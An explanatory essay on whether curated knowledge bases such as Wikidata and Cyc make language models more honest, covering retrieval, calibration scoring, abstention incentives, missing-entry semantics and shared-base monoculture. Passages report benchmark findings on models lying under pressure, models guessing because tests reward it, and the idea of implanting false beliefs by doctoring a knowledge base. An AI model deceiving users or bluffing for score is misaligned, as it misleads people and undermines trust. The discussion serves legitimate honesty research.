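# Do curated knowledge bases make language models more honest, or just differently wrong?

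## What a curated knowledge base is, how a model uses one, and what "honest" means

A curated knowledge base is a collection of facts or reference texts that people or programs select and check before adding them. Wikidata and Wikipedia are the best-known public examples, and clinical guidelines and official statistics also count. The open web does not count, because anyone can publish a page there without approval.

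Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They answer questions fluently, but some of their answers are false or unsupported by any source. Researchers call this hallucination, though they define it in several ways. To reduce it, developers connect models to curated knowledge bases. Software looks up relevant entries and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Developers hope that answers will be true more often and that the model will indicate when it lacks an answer. But the model may also reproduce the curators' slant and outdated entries, give answers that sound too certain, and repeat whatever someone slips into the collection.

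A curated knowledge base can make a model more honest or just wrong in a different way, depending on whether more of the model's answers are true, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether its answers reflect the evidence available to it. A lookup can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

Asked how many people live in Rome, a model working closed-book, that is, from its trained-in knowledge alone, might reply "about 2.8 million". It cannot point to where the number came from, and its training text probably contained several figures. At one time Wikipedia's English article on Rome, its Italian article and its list of Italian cities all gave different ones. Suppose instead that software first fetches a database entry giving 2,651,040, an estimate for 2010 from Istat, Italy's statistics institute. The model can now give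 an exact figure that anyone can check, but that figure is sixteen years old. If the model drops the year and presents the number as today's population, its answer is very likely wrong even though the entry is correct, and it will sound better than the vague answer it replaced.

### What a Wikidata entry contains

Wikidata is a knowledge graph hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation and edited by volunteers. It stores facts as linked statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Rome, population, 2,651,040". *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026) reports that Wikidata contains over 120 million items and around 20 billion of these statements.

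A bare triple would mislead in the case of Rome, so editors can add qualifiers, which here give the year (2010) and the method (estimation), and references, which here lead to Istat. Every statement also has one of three ranks, which Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* explains. "Normal" is the default and implies no judgement. Editors choose "preferred" for the most current value or the one that best represents consensus, so a city's present mayor outranks the former ones. They choose "deprecated" for values that contain known errors or that people no longer believe. The claim that Earth is at the centre of the cosmos can therefore stay in the database, with its references and a deprecated rank.

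A reference shows where a value came from, and a rank shows which value the editors think best, but neither certifies that the value is true. Vrandečić's *Wikidata*, a paper from the project's first year, described a database that would hold references for facts instead of facts, and would include contradictions. Similarly, the rule for editors is that a statement must be verifiable, meaning that some source makes the claim, whether or not the claim is true. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), which announced a Wikidata search service for language models, therefore somewhat overstates the case when it promises that models can draw on "verified data" and so hallucinate less. "Verifiable" would be more accurate, though some statements have no reference. In a snapshot from November 2025, *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found at least one reference on 72%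 of Wikidata's statements and at least one qualifier on 36%.

The format can record doubt. Editors can mark a value as unknown, as with the day Ambrose Bierce died, or record that no value exists, as with the countries that share a border with Australia. Both differ from an entry that nobody has filled in yet. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* examines other ways to record uncertain or competing claims, including qualifiers for the nature of a statement and the circumstances of its sourcing. A model that received all this information could convey the uncertainty in its answers.

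### Who decides what goes in

Wikidata falls somewhere between hand-built graphs and machine-written collections. Cyc, a decades-old project, is at the hand-built end. Its specialists write facts and rules that the public cannot edit. Some companies now work in a similar way on a smaller scale, fitting their documents into an ontology, a hand-written scheme of types and relations. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach is attractive for its reliability but takes a lot of labour, because somebody has to write the scheme and rewrite it as the field changes.

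Wikidata and Wikipedia let volunteers do this work publicly, on almost any subject. Guidelines and official statistics are narrower, and a committee or agency is responsible for every line. They are usually checked more strictly but have lower coverage (the share of questions whose answer the base contains).

Towards the machine end of the line, programs decide what to include. FactNet itself uses fixed matching rules to link 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to some 3 billion places in Wikipedia where the same fact seems to appear. Human auditors checked 4,200 of those links and judged 92% correct. Microsoft's GraphRAG goes further and builds a graph from whatever documents its user supplies, extracting the entities and relations automatically. The word "curated" fits less well here, since a program can misread a document and store the error in the same form as a fact. The open web is beyond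 the end of the line, because the only selection there happens when a search engine ranks its results.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

Most systems that connect a model to a knowledge base work with text. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages or facts relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers.

Before anyone asks a question, software prepares the texts by splitting them into chunks, because whole documents are too long to compare with the question. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used chunks of 80 to 140 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a short paragraph. If splitting puts "2,651,040" in one chunk and "as of 2010" in the next, a search may return the number without its year. The study therefore recorded, for each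 chunk size, whether the right answer survived the splitting.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (384 of them in that study), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it too, and the software looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a chunk's vector d:

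cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. This kind of search handles paraphrase well. Plain keyword matching is often safer for names, identifiers and other rare strings, so many systems run both and merge the rankings.

The first search is fast and rough. A reranker then puts the candidates in a better order, typically using a slower model that reads the question and the passage together. In the *Systems-Level Analysis* experiments, reranking changed little, perhaps because the reranker used nearly the same similarity score as the search.

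Next, the software inserts the best few chunks into the prompt, the text that the model receives, usually with an instruction to rely on them. Adding more chunks doesn't always help, because models use long contexts poorly. The model then generates its answer token by token. It still has what it learned in training, so it can follow the passage, ignore it, or combine it with that earlier learning. Graders who look only at the final answer cannot tell which of these happened. Tang and colleagues point out that such graders also cannot tell whether the system found evidence and ignored it or never found it.

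The last step is the citation, a marker that links a sentence to a passage. When the model writes the marker itself, the marker is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it can point to a passage that does not support the sentence.

In newer "agentic" systems, the model also controls whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. This avoids unnecessary lookups on easy questions. But it relies on the model to identify which questions it can't answer correctly without searching, and models do this poorly.

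### Querying a graph

A knowledge graph allows a stricter procedure, in which the system finds the entity the question is about, writes a formal query and reads the result.

Ambiguous names make it harder to find the right entry in a knowledge base. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses the sample question "Hamilton wins race in Monaco?" to show a language model that "Hamilton" should become "Lewis Hamilton". The software then searches Wikidata for each name the model extracts and takes the first hit. This will often work, but two Wikidata items have the label "Elvis Presley", the singer and his self-titled album. If the first hit is the wrong item, the system returns correct information about that item instead of the intended one.

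The query language is SPARQL. Canada is item Q16 in Wikidata and population is property P1082, so this line requests Canada's population:

`SELECT * { wd:Q16 wdt:P1082 ?value }`

The short form returns only the best-ranked values, without their dates, while a longer query also returns the dates and ranks. Many models can write valid SPARQL, but they do not reliably know which identifiers and relations Wikidata uses. In *GRASP* (2025) the model therefore alternates between reasoning and calls to the graph, where it can search for an entity, list some statements, try a query and revise it. Saadé (2025) presented a similar interface from Wikimedia Deutschland, which is meant to reduce invented identifiers. According to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*, the operators advise developers to find the right record by vector search and then read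 it through the graph. When the vector search launched, Wikidata had about 119 million entries. The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) reported that 30 million had been turned into vectors, so a failed search did not show that Wikidata lacked the item.

What the model reads depends on the tool it calls. Wikidata's documentation for the interface describes a quick lookup that lists an item's statements but omits qualifiers, references and deprecated values. A second tool returns them. A model that stops after the quick lookup gets Rome's population without the year or the attribution to Istat, so its user doesn't benefit from the format's ways of recording doubt.

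The same documentation advertises a plugin with the words "SPARQL = no hallucination", which is too strong. A query returns whatever the database holds for the entity named in it, but the model still has to write a sentence about the result and can add something the result doesn't support. In a sample run for a Wikidata connector on PyPI, the public archive of Python software, the query requests any one film directed by Bong Joon-ho, the database returns *Mother*, and the model replies that it recommends *Mother*. The record supports the claim about the director but not the recommendation.

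### True, honest, grounded, calibrated

The *Mother* reply raises a question of groundedness, which is whether the cited or retrieved source supports the claim. Truthfulness is how often the model's claims are true. Honesty is whether the model asserts what it has reason to believe and discloses its doubts, whether or not its claims turn out to be true. Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

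To see how these differ, suppose a library opened in 1901, but the knowledge base lists 1911, citing an old guidebook, and a model retrieves that record.

| The model's reply | True? | Grounded in the record? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1911", and the model accepts the record | No | Yes | Yes |
| "1911", though the model answers "1901" to a neutral question with the record in view | No | Yes | No |
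| "1901", citing the record | Yes | No | About the date, yes; about the source, no |
| "The record gives 1911, but I have also seen 1901 and cannot settle it" | Asserts no date | First half only | Yes |

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A good knowledge base gives the model better material for its beliefs, which may make its answers more accurate, but it doesn't change whether the model states what it believes. A gain in accuracy therefore cannot by itself show a gain in honesty.

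The paper favors holding AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty, because outsiders can check a statement against the facts without first settling what a machine believes. It also argues that a system rewarded for a falsehood can satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe it, and that a developer could cause this deliberately. Doctoring a knowledge base would be an easy way to do so.

Their proposed standard targets "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. If outside sources misled the system, they think the falsehood was probably not negligent and should not be penalised. This excuse doesn't fit retrieval well, because somebody chose the source. They also note that a system with no beliefs and no statements satisfies all three definitions, so a count of false or dishonest answers means little unless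 abstentions are counted too.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 test items concerns a checkable proposition, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers give the model one prompt with a reason to lie about the proposition, and separate neutral prompts about the same fact. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief. A second model extracts what each reply asserted. The benchmark scores honesty by comparing what the model asserted when it had a reason to lie with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. Evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief form a separate category and do not count as lies.

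In the main comparison, the share of items on which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those models and rates are long out of date, but the relation between accuracy and honesty is of more lasting interest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). Small differences between models deserve little weight because the automatic scoring matched human labels only 86% of the time in a check of 150 examples.

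Applying MASK to a model that retrieves takes some care, because retrieval is supposed to change what the model believes. MASK avoids prompts that present new evidence, since these might change the model's beliefs instead of testing whether it lies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six prompt types. The closest to retrieval is "situation-provided facts", in which the prompt privately gives the model the facts and then encourages it to tell the user something else. A fair test of a retrieving model would have to ask the neutral question with the retrieved passage still in its context. Otherwise, a model that has learned something from the passage will appear to be lying. MASK also tests only for outright false statements, so a model that keeps quiet about its doubts passes, and detecting that kind of dishonesty requires other measures.

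### Scoring confidence

One of them is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Calibration has to be measured over many answers, so it can't be judged from one reply about a library.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number of answers in it, n_b:

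ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

The Brier score skips the bins. It squares the distance between each confidence p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and takes the mean:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better for both the ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives three answers at 90% confidence, two of them right, and two answers at 60%, one of them right. In the 90% bin, the share of right answers is 0.667, which is 0.233 below the stated confidence. In the 60% bin, it is 0.5, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.1 = 0.18. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.36) / 5 = 0.27, and most of it comes from the wrong answer given at 90% confidence.

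The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Here are the same five answers, three right and two wrong, with different confidences attached:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example above | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the right answers, 10% on the wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A model that gives every answer 60% confidence gets a perfect ECE if 60% of its answers are correct, but those scores don't help a user decide which answers to trust. The confidence scores of the model in the last row separate right answers from wrong ones almost completely, yet its ECE is worse.

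Abstention can raise a model's accuracy while worsening its calibration. If the model in the first row withholds its two 60% answers, the share of its given answers that are right rises from 60% to 67%. But its ECE also rises, from 0.18 to 0.23, because the confident mistake remains and now makes up one third of the answers given.

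## What theory says retrieval can and cannot fix

A model connected to a curated knowledge base can go wrong in two situations. It may have the relevant entry and still answer falsely, because the entry is false or the model misuses it. Or it may have no relevant entry and guess. Correcting the base helps only in the first situation, so the benefit depends on how often each occurs.

### A formula for wrong answers

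Let c be coverage, r the share of covered questions for which the search finds the entry, q the share of entries that are true, and u the share of found entries that the model uses faithfully. When the search finds nothing, the model abstains with frequency b, and a share g of its remaining guesses are right. The share of questions that get a wrong answer is then

wrong = cr(1 − qu) + (1 − cr)(1 − b)(1 − g)

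With the invented but plausible values c = 0.7, r = 0.9, q = 0.95, u = 0.97, b = 0.6 and g = 0.3, the model has an entry for 63% of questions and gets 7.85% of those wrong, which adds 4.9 percentage points to the overall error rate. It abstains on 60% of the remaining questions, but its wrong guesses on the rest add another 10.4 points. In total, the model answers about 15% of questions wrongly, and two thirds of these errors are unrelated to the quality of the base.

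| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 62% | 15% | 22% |
| Every entry true (q = 1) | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Less abstention (b = 0.2) | 67% | 26% | 7% |
| Both changes | 70% | 23% | 7% |

Making every entry true removes only 3 points of error, while a fall in abstention from 60% to 20% adds 10. In the last row, the operator perfects the base but the model abstains less when it has a source, as some experiments have found, and users get more wrong answers than before. A fall in abstention from 60% to 48% would cancel the whole gain from a perfect base.

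This depends on the values. If the model has a relevant entry for 95% of questions, the entries contribute 7.5 points of error and the guesses only 1.4, so the base matters most. An assistant that answers only questions about one hospital's guidelines might come close to that coverage, but a general chatbot probably would not. Adding entries lowers the error rate only while 1 − qu is smaller than (1 − b)(1 − g). If a model always abstained when it found nothing, a bigger base would give it more right answers and more wrong ones.

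The formula simplifies in four ways. It counts every departure from an entry as an error, although a model that overrides a false entry may be right. It multiplies the stages as if they were independent, but *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes brittle chains in which one stage's errors cascade into the next. It assumes that the model can detect a failed search. A vector search usually returns the nearest chunks whether or not they are relevant, so the model may get a misleading passage instead of none, and its guesses may then be worse than its closed-book answers. Finally, the formula treats b and g as separate, but a model that withholds its weakest guesses raises both.

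### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models guess on questions they can't answer. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and their argument has one part for each stage of training.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that never saw a person's birthday cannot tell the true date from the 364 others. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, this share is roughly a lower bound on the model's error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

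The bound applies only to models whose probabilities match the text in a certain weak sense, so other systems can escape it. The paper's example is a system that answers from a database of questions and answers, plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, and its q, u and b in the formula above all equal 1. A perfect database would not be enough to prevent hallucination without perfect abstention.

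Developers could train models towards this behaviour in the second stage, post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In the table above, the model that abstains less gives far more wrong answers but scores 67% on accuracy, against 62% for the more cautious model, so a developer who selects models by accuracy will choose it.

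They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a mistake loses one point, so the cautious model in the table would score 47 points per hundred questions and the bolder one 41.

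They accept that retrieval reduces hallucination but do not consider it a complete fix. The result about grading holds for any language model, including one with retrieval, so the incentive to guess returns whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a related problem in training retrieval systems, where a reward based only on correctness is the same for a confident mistake and a hesitant one.

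*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in Nature, adds that search will never bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. In an experiment on 4,326 factual questions, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was deducted for each mistake, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so it would do worse on a leaderboard that reports accuracy.

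Changing the tests may not be enough to change the products. Wei Xing argues in an article carried by ScienceAlert that users want confident answers and that checking confidence takes extra computation, so companies have commercial reasons to prefer a model that guesses.

### Whether models can tell what they don't know

A more basic objection is that a model with perfect incentives would still have to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that models can do this well enough. They argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from encoding more facts in models, and few from improving models' ability to detect the limits of their knowledge.

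Their measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the studies they review, it mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They then simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of answers wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining, it must discard 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. On this account, developers let models guess partly because abstaining would make them much less useful. Yona and colleagues want models to give doubtful answers with an honest hedge, an option the formula above leaves out.

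Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found another obstacle in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, up to 100, and the models still answered almost everything. In the Nature experiment, by contrast, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain the conflict, so it is unclear how far a stated penalty alone can change behaviour. Wang and colleagues also tried withholding any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty, instead of letting the model decide. On a very hard set of questions, this improved all ten scores under high penalties, but every score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering.

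Training seems to work better than instructions. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changed the reward used to train Qwen3-8B, a small model that had rarely abstained. Afterwards it abstained on 55% of one set of questions, mostly ones it would have got wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. That supports Kalai and colleagues, since changing the incentive produced sensible abstention. But 60% of its remaining answers were wrong, as Yona and colleagues would predict. Better incentives can evidently raise b, but how many right answers the model gives up depends on how well it can tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

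Retrieval could help here because it shows whether a search found anything, a signal that a closed-book model lacks. But Yona and colleagues argue that tools solve the problem of storing facts, not the problem of control. The model must still weigh what it finds against what it learned in training, and decide what to conclude when the knowledge base has no entry.

### What a missing entry means

Database theorists distinguish the closed-world assumption, under which any statement missing from a knowledge base is false, from the open-world assumption, under which it is unknown. The distinction goes back to a 1977 workshop paper, which *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) quotes.

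The closed-world reading works well for complete lists, such as an airline's passenger list, but poorly for general knowledge bases. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that Freebase, an early public knowledge graph, had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it. A closed-world reading would imply that those people have no birthplace. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of using a knowledge base with 500 Bob Dylan songs to check whether he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. Unless the base names another composer, it can only support the answer "maybe", even though the idea is absurd.

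*A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) gives the example of a table that lists products with their known allergens. If someone asks which products are free of gluten, a closed-world reading, which treats anything not recorded as false, includes soy sauce in the answer, though it may well contain gluten that nobody has entered yet. A model that reads the table this way will tell a person with coeliac disease that soy sauce is safe, and may cite a curated source for it. The answer can be dangerous even if every entry in the table is true. It would be true and honest for the model to say instead that the table lists no gluten for soy sauce.

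*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, a 2023 survey, describes partial closed-world assumptions, which treat some parts of a knowledge base as complete and leave the rest open. One version assumes that if a base lists any value for a relation, it lists them all, so a person with one recorded child is assumed to have no others. This is often reasonable, but it fails when an editor recorded only some of the values. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) recommends storing informative negative statements explicitly. This removes the ambiguity where editors do it, though nobody can record everything that is false.

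Models can have trouble even when they are told how to interpret missing information. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave six models small sets of facts and rules, for instance about whether a software service may go live when the record doesn't mention its approval. Each scenario came in three versions, with an open-world, a closed-world or a partial rule. Where the rule changed the answer, Llama 4 Scout got all three versions right in 18% of scenarios and Llama 4 Maverick in 99%, the lowest and highest scores. Three of the models that scored between these two were too cautious under the partial rule. They never said "no" when they should have said "unknown", but they recognised a justified "no" only 50% to 62% of the time.

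Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, found many errors in the opposite direction. They asked, for example, whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and showed the model a list of titles without the phrase. The correct answer is "no" if the list is the conference's full index, but "unknown" if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search. Models from three families often treated partial lists as complete, especially when the wording only implied that something was missing. Changing the prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

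The results probably differ because ClosureBench states the rule, whereas Min and colleagues often left the model to infer it. Ordinary retrieval is more like the second case. The model sees only the few top-ranked chunks, which are a partial list even if the knowledge base is complete, and it usually isn't told this in the prompt.

### When many models share one base

Suppose a user checks an answer by asking three assistants. With the values used earlier, an assistant that has found an entry gives a wrong answer 7.85% of the time. If the three use separate bases and err independently, they are all wrong on about one question in 2,000, so their agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right. If they share a base, all three will repeat a false entry on about 4.6% of questions, or one in 22. Each assistant is as accurate as before, but the user gains very little evidence by asking the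 other two.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent sources. For N sources whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents built on the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training text as one cause. Neither study tested how much correlation a shared knowledge base would add. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that how much agreement is "too much" depends on how much one would expect from independent models, since some questions are hard for all of them.

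Developers may still have good reason to choose the same knowledge base. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately but leave society worse off, because the failures coincide. The best available knowledge base could have the same effect if many developers adopted it.

Sharing a knowledge base can still make errors easier to find and fix. A false belief trained into ten models has to be found and removed ten times, usually by retraining, whereas one edit to a shared base corrects every system that consults it. More people also see each error, so if every reader is equally likely to report a false entry, ten times as many readers should produce the first report about ten times sooner.

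This argument depends on readers having some reason to suspect the entry. Disagreement between assistants is one of the most common reasons, and a shared base removes it. The argument therefore works best for facts that people can check against their own experience, such as a shop's opening hours, and worst for obscure facts that they know only from the assistants. It also assumes that the systems consult the live base. A system that relies on an old copy will keep repeating the error after editors have fixed it.

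## The record of the large knowledge-base projects

The share of a knowledge base's entries that are true partly determines how much it can help a model. The large projects have estimated this share in such different ways that their results are hard to compare, and Cyc, the oldest, never published an estimate. The projects also set out to store different kinds of knowledge, with Cyc's staff writing down what everybody knows and most later projects collecting facts that people look up.

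### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense. Lenat (1995) gives examples of its rules: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books rarely state such things because their readers already know them.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how the staff found these rules. A specialist read random texts and looked for places where the writer relied on unstated knowledge. For example, if a text describes someone leading a horse into a barn while "its head" is wet, the head must be the horse's, because barns don't have heads. The specialist wrote down that horses have heads, generalised this to animals, and translated it into formal logic. Software then flagged any existing rules that seemed to contradict the new one. Often both rules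 were right in different contexts, so the staff filed each under its own context. For example, Jedi exist in *Star Wars* but not in the real world. Someone checked every rule by hand before it went into the knowledge base.

One general rule can replace many specific ones. Cyc's staff would have needed about 100 million rules like "no moose is a mouse" to cover every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. Instead, they gave Cyc the biologists' classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one includes the other.

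To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and prefers the more specific arguments. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque. Cyc can print the whole argument with the source of every premise, which is more than most systems with citations offer. The conclusion can still be false, because most premises have exceptions. If an argument used 100 independent premises, each right 99% of the time, they would all be right only 37% of the time.

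Cyc can also miss conclusions that follow from its rules. Lenat says in a footnote that the general theorem prover, the part meant to handle any question, timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off and relied on about 1,100 faster, specialized programs. If these programs find no answer, the rules may still imply one.

Nobody outside the company can say how accurate Cyc is. In 2015, Marcus and Ernest Davis complained that no systematic evaluation of its contents or abilities had been published, although several organisations had done private ones. Marcus's 2023 paper with Lenat explains the system through examples and reports no accuracy test.

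*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) estimates that Cyc contained about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat expected Cyc to learn by reading once it knew enough. Around 1990 he hoped to reach that point by 1995, but in a 2006 test only about half of Cyc's translations from English into its own language were correct. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported on Cyc's commercial launch, including a project to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, the free partial version, in 2017.

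Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Even *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the project's aims, describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm, and suggests this may be because the system is closed. But Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* as the root of widely used techniques for representing context and organising hierarchies.

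### Should models learn from Cyc?

Lenat and Marcus think a trustworthy AI needs sixteen abilities, some of which concern honesty. It should know what it doesn't know, present wild guesses less readily than well-supported claims, and trace its answers to their sources. They argue that language models lack most of the sixteen and that a system like Cyc could supply many of them. Cyc could challenge a model's false claims, generate common-sense statements for its training, and draw inferences for the model to put into words.

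In return, the model could translate English into Cyc's logic. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, its formula wrongly represented the date as the thing that touched the object. They still thought correcting such drafts might be easier than having Cyc translate from scratch.

Their best example comes from another project with the Cleveland Clinic. A statistical analysis of patients' genomes had found many links between mutations and diseases, but most of the signal was noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. The chains often implied something else that researchers could check in the patient records, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels. This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of system, because the data can refute the explanation. But Lenat and Marcus don't report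 how many of the predictions were correct.

Sutton (2019), by contrast, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that 70 years of AI research show general methods that exploit growing computing power to be the most effective by a large margin. Researchers keep adding their own knowledge because it helps during a typical project, but he argues that "building in how we think we think" doesn't work in the long run.

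On common sense, the record favours Sutton. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus got contradictory answers from ChatGPT, first that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Today's models rarely make that kind of mistake, and the improvement came from more training and computation, with no visible contribution from Cyc.

But Sutton's argument is much weaker for arbitrary facts. No amount of computation will reveal an obscure person's birthday or this year's population of Rome unless someone has recorded it. According to Lenat and Marcus, almost all of Cyc's hand-written entries are general rules, and Cyc looks up most ordinary facts online or in other databases. Cyc's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether Wikidata can help a model.

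Overwhelming evidence supports Liu's verdict on Lenat's goal of building a general intelligence. The more modest idea that a collection of checked rules could catch a language model's errors might still be right, but Cyc has never taken part in a public benchmark, so supporters of the idea have little evidence to offer.

### Facts copied from Wikipedia and the web

DBpedia and YAGO, which both appeared in 2007, avoided most of the manual work by extracting facts from Wikipedia. DBpedia's programs read infoboxes, the summary tables beside many articles. Volunteers decide which infobox labels mean the same thing. YAGO's programs also used article categories, so an article in the category "1879 births" yielded a birth year. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) points out that such projects also inherit Wikipedia's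 decisions about which names refer to the same thing. For example, Wikipedia already has separate articles for Munich the city and *Munich* the film.

YAGO's creators estimated its accuracy by asking people to compare samples of its facts with the Wikipedia articles they came from. This measures groundedness, because a fact that YAGO copied correctly from a mistaken article counts as correct. Researchers asked experts and paid crowd workers to find errors in samples of DBpedia's facts. Both projects still publish data, though YAGO now takes most of its facts from Wikidata. Agreement between these knowledge bases is weak evidence for a fact, since the entries may all come from one wrong Wikipedia article.

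Freebase let the public edit a database directly and also imported large existing collections. Google bought the company behind it in 2010 and used the data for the fact panels beside its search results. Freebase had large gaps. For example, many of its entries for people had no birthplace. Google later closed it and offered the contents to Wikidata, but only part of them moved. The transfer required matching Freebase's topics and relations to Wikidata's, and many facts lacked a source that Wikidata's editors would accept, so the editors reviewed proposed statements instead of importing everything.

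Carnegie Mellon University researchers designed NELL to run with almost no human editing. From 2010 the program processed web pages around the clock, starting from a list of categories and relations with a few examples of each. It looked for phrases that often appeared near the known examples, used them to find new examples, added those with the highest confidence scores, and repeated the process. One mistake could therefore lead to more. After NELL filed internet cookies under baked goods, it began to treat "delete" as something people do to baked goods, and filed computer files there too. The researchers had tried to prevent this drift with rules about which categories can overlap and by comparing several extraction methods, but precision on samples still fell as the run went on. They then began correcting NELL by hand occasionally.

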